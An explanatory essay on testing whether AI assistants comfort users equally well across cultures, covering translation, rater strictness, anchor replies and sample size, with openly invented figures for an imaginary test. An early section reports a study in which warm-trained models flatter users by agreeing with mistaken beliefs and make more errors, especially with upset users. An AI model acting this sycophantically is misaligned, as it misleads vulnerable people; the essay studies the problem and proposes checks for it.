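Even a correct guess about someone's culture may help little. Suppose 60% of Polish readers prefer a practical reply and 40% a warm one. A model that always sends Poles the practical reply disappoints 40 users in 100, compared with 50 for a model that chooses at random. Knowing the country therefore helps ten users in 100, and asking a short question might help many more. The guess is more useful when nearly everyone in a country agrees, but it is also more likely to offend when the model brings up stereotypes such as filial piety or windmills.

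### What warmth can cost

A developer who finds that users in some country like warm replies might train the model to be warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what else this training changes.

They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The original and warm models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also mentioned a feeling or a mistaken belief. In one example, the user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees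 with him.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The article's summary gives the increase in error rate as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on questions with nothing added was 7.4 points. Even that is large, given that the original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task.

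Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not cause the errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for Llama-8b. A company that relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

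The experiment does not show that Claude is less accurate in Hindi and Arabic, the languages in which Anthropic found its replies warmest. It compared different versions of a model, whereas Claude's Hindi and Russian replies come from the same version. The differences in warmth between Claude's languages may also be much smaller than those the experiment deliberately produced through training. Anthropic's scale places accuracy opposite warmth, but it records whether a reply *expresses* a concern for accuracy, not whether its facts are right.

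If Claude turned out to make more mistakes in Hindi, warmth would be only one possible cause. Models usually learn from much less Hindi text than English text, which could cause errors in a reply of any tone. To test whether warmth contributes, researchers would have to compare warmer and cooler Hindi replies to the same questions.

The results give developers a reason to check for sycophancy in the languages where a model is warmest, particularly when a user is both upset and mistaken. They also matter to companies that adapt a chatbot to a country by instructing it to be friendly. When Ibrahim and colleagues used such an instruction instead of training the models to be warmer, accuracy sometimes fell too, but the drop was smaller and did not occur in every model or task.

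A warm reply can still be correct. If the grieving man believes he can safely stop taking his heart tablets until after the funeral, the model can be kind and still tell him to call his doctor first. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but they have not tested whether this works.

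## What would a sound cross-cultural test look like?

A developer who wants to know whether an assistant comforts people as well in Korean and Arabic as in English will not find a ready-made test, but researchers have tried out most of the parts one would need. The figures in this section come from published studies, except those for the imaginary test, which are invented.

### What counts as success?

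The developer first has to choose a target. In this example, the target is local norms, so adults in the United States, South Korea and Egypt should find replies in their own language equally supportive. The developer specifies countries rather than languages because Arabic speakers from Morocco to Iraq may not all want the same kind of consolation. Safety advice should be equally good everywhere, so the developer checks it separately against a list that includes the right local crisis line.

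Native speakers rate from 1 to 5 how well each reply would support the person who wrote the message. They also say whether it is too cold, about right or too warm. A few reverse-keyed statements, such as "This reply would leave the person feeling alone", help identify raters who agree with every statement.

The developer also decides in advance how large a difference would matter, say 0.3 points. The replies count as equally good only if the whole margin of error around the measured difference lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test can easily miss one.

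### Translated messages or local ones?

The test needs comparable messages in three languages, which back-translation can help check. One translator puts an English message into Korean, another translates the Korean back into English without seeing the original, and the developer compares the two English texts. This catches lost meaning, but it can miss stiff Korean, because a word-for-word translation often translates back into nearly the same English.

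The second edition of the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests* has 18 guidelines, only some of which concern translation. Developers should first check that the quality they want to measure means much the same in each population. Later they should try out the adapted test on a small sample and document their changes. As an alternative to back-translation, the guidance describes having two people translate independently and a third reconcile their versions. This directs attention to the Korean text, which the model will read.

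With local authorship, a Korean writer gets a short description of a situation (a man's father died last month and he can't concentrate at work) and writes the message as a Korean would. The message will sound natural, but it may also be longer or sadder than the American one, and the model may respond to those differences instead of to the language.

Evidence from knowledge tests favours writing a test locally when its subject is local. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (*Gold vs. Translation*, 2026) ran 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, an English exam benchmark, and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For school and university subjects, the translated and local tests ranked about 95% of model pairs in the same order. For facts about Sweden, they agreed on only about 75%. The Swedish facts test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format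 may explain some of the disagreement.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, in Chinese, models' scores on a locally written exam correlated at 0.68 with people's judgements of the models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU.

How questions are translated affects comparisons between languages more than it affects rankings of models. *MultiLoKo* (2025) has 500 locally sourced questions in each of 31 languages, with translations into and out of English. Replacing the human translations with machine ones barely changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.97) but changed the estimated difficulty of some languages by up to 12 points. A developer could mistake an error of that size for a cultural difference.

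The two methods work well together. Writers in each of the three countries write a third of 100 shared messages, and translators put every message into the other two languages. If the Korean replies are worse only when the message was translated from English or Arabic, the translation is the likely cause.

Some situations have no equivalent in another culture. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call a concept with no counterpart elsewhere a "cultural vacancy". Their example is the Chinese *yuan*, roughly a destined bond between people, which the Spanish *destino* does not capture. They first collected concepts that recur across cultures, then added others specific to one culture.

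The imaginary test therefore also has 40 local messages per country. For example, a Korean mother worries about her son's military service, an Egyptian student has failed the school-leaving exam, and an American can't pay a hospital bill. These messages can show which of two models does better in Korea, but a gap between the Korean and American averages would mean little because the problems are different.

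### Separating language from background

A message in Korean indicates both which language to use and where the writer probably comes from. To separate these, the developer varies them independently. Each message is written in every language, first with the line "My flight home leaves on Friday" and then in versions where the flight home is to Busan, Denver or Cairo. Naming the destination suggests the writer's background without making the message sadder.

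Here are the invented results for one easily counted feature, the share of replies that suggest turning to the family for help:

| Language of the message | No background cue | Korean cue |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 35% |
| Korean | 40% | 45% |

Writing in Korean raises the share by 20 points without the cue and by 10 points with it. The cue raises it by 15 points in English but only 5 in Korean, presumably because the language already suggests a Korean writer. If the developer had compared only the top left and bottom right cells, they would have found a 25-point difference but couldn't have told how much came from the language and how much from the cue.

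Unlike counting a feature, rating the replies requires cultural judgement. Koreans who are comfortable in English should rate the English replies to Korean users, since an American might apply the wrong norm.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used a similar design with ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, and a sentence naming one of nine countries. With the country named, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.14 points more group-oriented in the local language than in English on a five-point scale, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.14 points more individualist. Averaging the two models would have hidden both effects.

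These effects are tentative. Their p-values were 0.017 and 0.034, and the usual correction for testing three models requires a value below 0.0167. The comparisons also reuse the same ten dilemmas across countries, so they are not independent.

A model may answer better in the local language without understanding the culture better. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that local-language prompts reduced models' errors about everyday norms by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points. To test whether this reflected knowledge of the particular society, the researchers then combined four societies with four languages.

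### Cues that do not name a country

Few people state their nationality before asking for help, so *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) puts cues about a user's culture in earlier conversations. The benchmark has 60 invented users, ten each from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture. Each user has 18 earlier conversations with an assistant and then asks 52 health questions taken from real forums, making 3,120 cases in total.

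The users do not all follow their culture's norms. A random draw decides whether each user accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each of the culture's values, and the average score of the values behind a norm determines the user's position on it. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions depends on respect for authority and on politeness. A user who accepts both values follows the norm, one who rejects both avoids it, and one who accepts only one is neutral.

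The researchers removed statements such as "I am from [country]" but kept greetings like *Namaste* and mentions of halal food. Users directly state practices such as deferring to elders, while their communication norms show only in how they write.

GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist for each user and judged how many of its recommendations a reply met. The follow rate covers norms that the user follows, and the avoid rate covers those that the user rejects:

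| What the model received | GPT-5.2, follow | GPT-5.2, avoid | Gemini 2.5 Pro, follow | Gemini 2.5 Pro, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the health question | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| The earlier conversations too | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| The conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| A list of the user's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

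In the first row, GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47.3% without knowing anything about the user, because a generic answer seldom mentions tradition. The earlier conversations added only 4.4 points to its avoid rate and 3.0 to its follow rate. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly attribute the high avoid rates to a Western default. Without the no-cue condition, we would have taken the model's respectable avoid rate as evidence of sensitivity it did not show.

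The low follow rates are harder to interpret. Even with a list of the norms, the models met only about a quarter of the recommendations, so they may be ignoring the norms. The checklists may also include things that a good answer about a rash would leave out. Human answers to CCBench's own questions would help to settle this, but CCBench, like CulturalPersonas, has none.

The scoring is also questionable. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, selected the questions, wrote the checklists and judged the replies. On 50 replies, it agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time.

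A model that doesn't adapt to a cultural cue may have failed to infer the user's background, or may have inferred it without using it in the response. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, distinguished these cases by also asking models where the user came from. After a single hint, such as the name of a French shop, the best models identified the country about 80% of the time. Their choice of units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, improved much less. Telling models to infer the user's background before answering largely closed the gap, at least in the bigger models.

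The developer can add the same check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, where the grieving writer is from. Units are an easier case, though, because Celsius is the correct temperature scale in France, while people there can be consoled in more than one correct way.

### Correcting for strict raters

American raters give the English replies an average of 4.1, and Korean raters give the Korean replies 3.5. The Korean replies may be worse, or the Korean raters may be stricter. More ratings from the same two panels would not help, because no rater reads replies in both languages.

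Survey researchers also face the problem that people from different cultures can use the same rating scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of Kerala, where people live longer than in any other Indian state but report the most illness. The paper proposes having respondents rate both themselves and several invented people in short descriptions. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in how they rate the invented people show differences in how they use the scale.

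In the imaginary test, 25 anchor replies serve this purpose. People wrote them, translators translated them into all three languages, and the raters see them mixed in with the model's replies, without labels.

| | American raters, English | Korean raters, Korean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Anchor replies | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| **Corrected gap** | | | **0.2** |

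The raw gap is the difference in the quality of the model's replies plus the difference in strictness. The anchor gap is the difference in the quality of the anchors plus the same difference in strictness. Subtracting the anchor gap from the raw gap removes strictness, but the remaining 0.2 is the model's own gap only if the anchors are equally good in both cultures. If they are 0.3 points worse for Koreans than for Americans, the model's real gap is 0.5.

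King and colleagues call this assumption vignette equivalence. They also assume response consistency, which here means that raters judge the anchors by the same standard as the other replies. Response consistency would fail if Korean raters recognised machine-written text and gave only that text lower scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) warns that researchers have not formally tested many such anchors against either assumption.

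One way to test equivalence is to have writers in each country produce a third of the anchors. Suppose the gap is 0.7 on the American anchors, 0.1 on the Korean ones and 0.4 on the Egyptian ones. The average is still about 0.4, but the anchors are not equivalent, and the corrected gap could be from −0.1 to 0.5 depending on which set the developer trusts.

Simple subtraction also treats each panel as if it were one person. A many-facet Rasch model estimates the severity of every rater separately. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies it to ratings of summaries, gives the formula

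ln(*P*(next score up) ÷ *P*(current score)) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold between the two scores

For example, suppose a reply has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.3, and the threshold between scores of 3 and 4 is 0. If the rater's severity is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the rater is 1.6 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. If the severity is 0.9, the right-hand side is −0.2, and the rater is only 0.8 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3.

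The formula still requires anchors or bilingual raters, because without them the data cannot show whether low scores come from a strict panel or poor replies. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also cautions that severity may not be constant. Korean raters might be strict about effusive replies and lenient about brief ones, so the anchors should include both kinds of reply. *Rating the Raters* (2026) advises treating a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the concept, instead of adjusting the statistical model until it fits.

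### How many messages are enough?

Each shared message gives one difference between its English and Korean ratings. The smallest average difference that the test can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of messages)

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 100 messages and a standard deviation of 1, the result is 2.8 × 1 ÷ 10, or 0.28 points.

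The anchors make the test less precise. If the gap on the 25 anchors has a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard error is 0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.1, the same as that of the raw gap. The corrected gap then has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.40. The corrected gap of 0.2 has a margin of error of 0.28, so the true gap could lie between −0.08 and 0.48. The developer therefore can't conclude that the Korean replies are worse, or that they are equally good.

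To improve the test, the developer needs to know where the variation comes from. These invented variances add up to the standard deviation of 1:

| Source | What differs | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The gap between languages is larger for some situations than for others | 0.20 |
| Wording | The model replies differently when the writer puts the same problem another way | 0.05 |
| Repeated sample | The model replies differently to an identical message | 0.05 |
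| Rater | Two people disagree about the same reply | 0.30 |

The last three affect both languages, so they count twice, and the total is 0.20 + 2 × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.30) = 1. With two wordings of each message, two replies to each wording and three raters per reply, the total falls to 0.20 + 2 × (0.05 ÷ 2 + 0.05 ÷ 4 + 0.30 ÷ 12) = 0.325. The test could then detect a gap of 0.16 before the anchor correction, using 1,200 ratings per language.

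Collecting one rating for each of 400 messages would do slightly better (0.14) with a third of the ratings. New messages are therefore usually a better use of money than repeat ratings, although someone has to write them. Some replies still need several raters to show how much people disagree.

### Messages that behave differently

An average gap of 0.2 may hide a gap of 1.3 on one message, perhaps one about a quarrel with a mother-in-law. When measurement invariance fails for a single item, psychologists call it "differential item functioning". The developer looks for it by comparing each message's gap with the average of the others. Among 100 messages, about five will stand out by chance at the 5% level, so the developer needs a stricter threshold or a second sample.

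Native speakers then read the messages that stand out. An awkward translation is a good reason to drop a message. But if the model responded to it by telling a Korean woman to confront her mother-in-law in front of the family, the message should stay, because the test is meant to reveal such faults. This analysis can't detect strictness that lowers all the ratings equally, so it does not replace the anchors.

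### Would the result survive a different setup?

Didenko and colleagues checked whether model rankings were stable on GYROval, the English and Russian benchmark of cultural values. They ranked the models separately for each topic, role, language and temperature (the setting for randomness), and calculated how well the rankings agreed. They also estimated the highest agreement they could expect from perfectly stable models. This maximum is below 1 for topics and roles because each topic or role has its own scenarios.

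| What changed | Obedience or self-determination: agreement (highest expected) | Sacred or secular values: agreement (highest expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| Language | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Topic | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

Role had the largest effect relative to the maximum possible. A developer testing emotional support should therefore check whether the result holds when the model acts as a general assistant, a friend or a counsellor.

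GYROval also shows why repeated answers should not count as new evidence. Most models answered each of the 225 scenarios 30 times, or 6,750 answers per model. With randomness turned off, the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. Treating all the answers as independent would make the margin of error about 5.5 times too small. It would also make 11 of 22 comparisons between English and Russian statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, whereas none is significant when each scenario counts as one observation.

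Language may still have an effect. Scores shifted by an average of 0.029 and 0.036 on the two 0-to-1 scales, and Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a shift of 0.03 typically takes about 1,000 items.

Robustness checks also miss any error that all the conditions share. In the scenarios whose answers the researchers could classify automatically, the answer that raises the score came second 91.5% of the time, and the order never changed in the main experiment. A model that prefers the second answer would score high in every role and both languages, so its rank would look stable. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers no longer have its sample size or results. They also used only one wording of the prompt. The developer should vary the answer order and the prompt wording wherever a test offers a choice of answers.

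### What to disclose

A report on such a test should include:

- the target, the countries and the smallest difference that matters, all fixed before the data came in
- the exact model versions, instructions and settings
- who wrote and translated each message, and which messages the developer dropped and why
- results for every combination of language and cue, including no cue
- the raters' backgrounds, their agreement with one another and their scores for the anchors
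- the raw gap, the corrected gap and its margin of error, with the number of messages as well as the number of ratings
- any change of wording, role or setting that altered the conclusion
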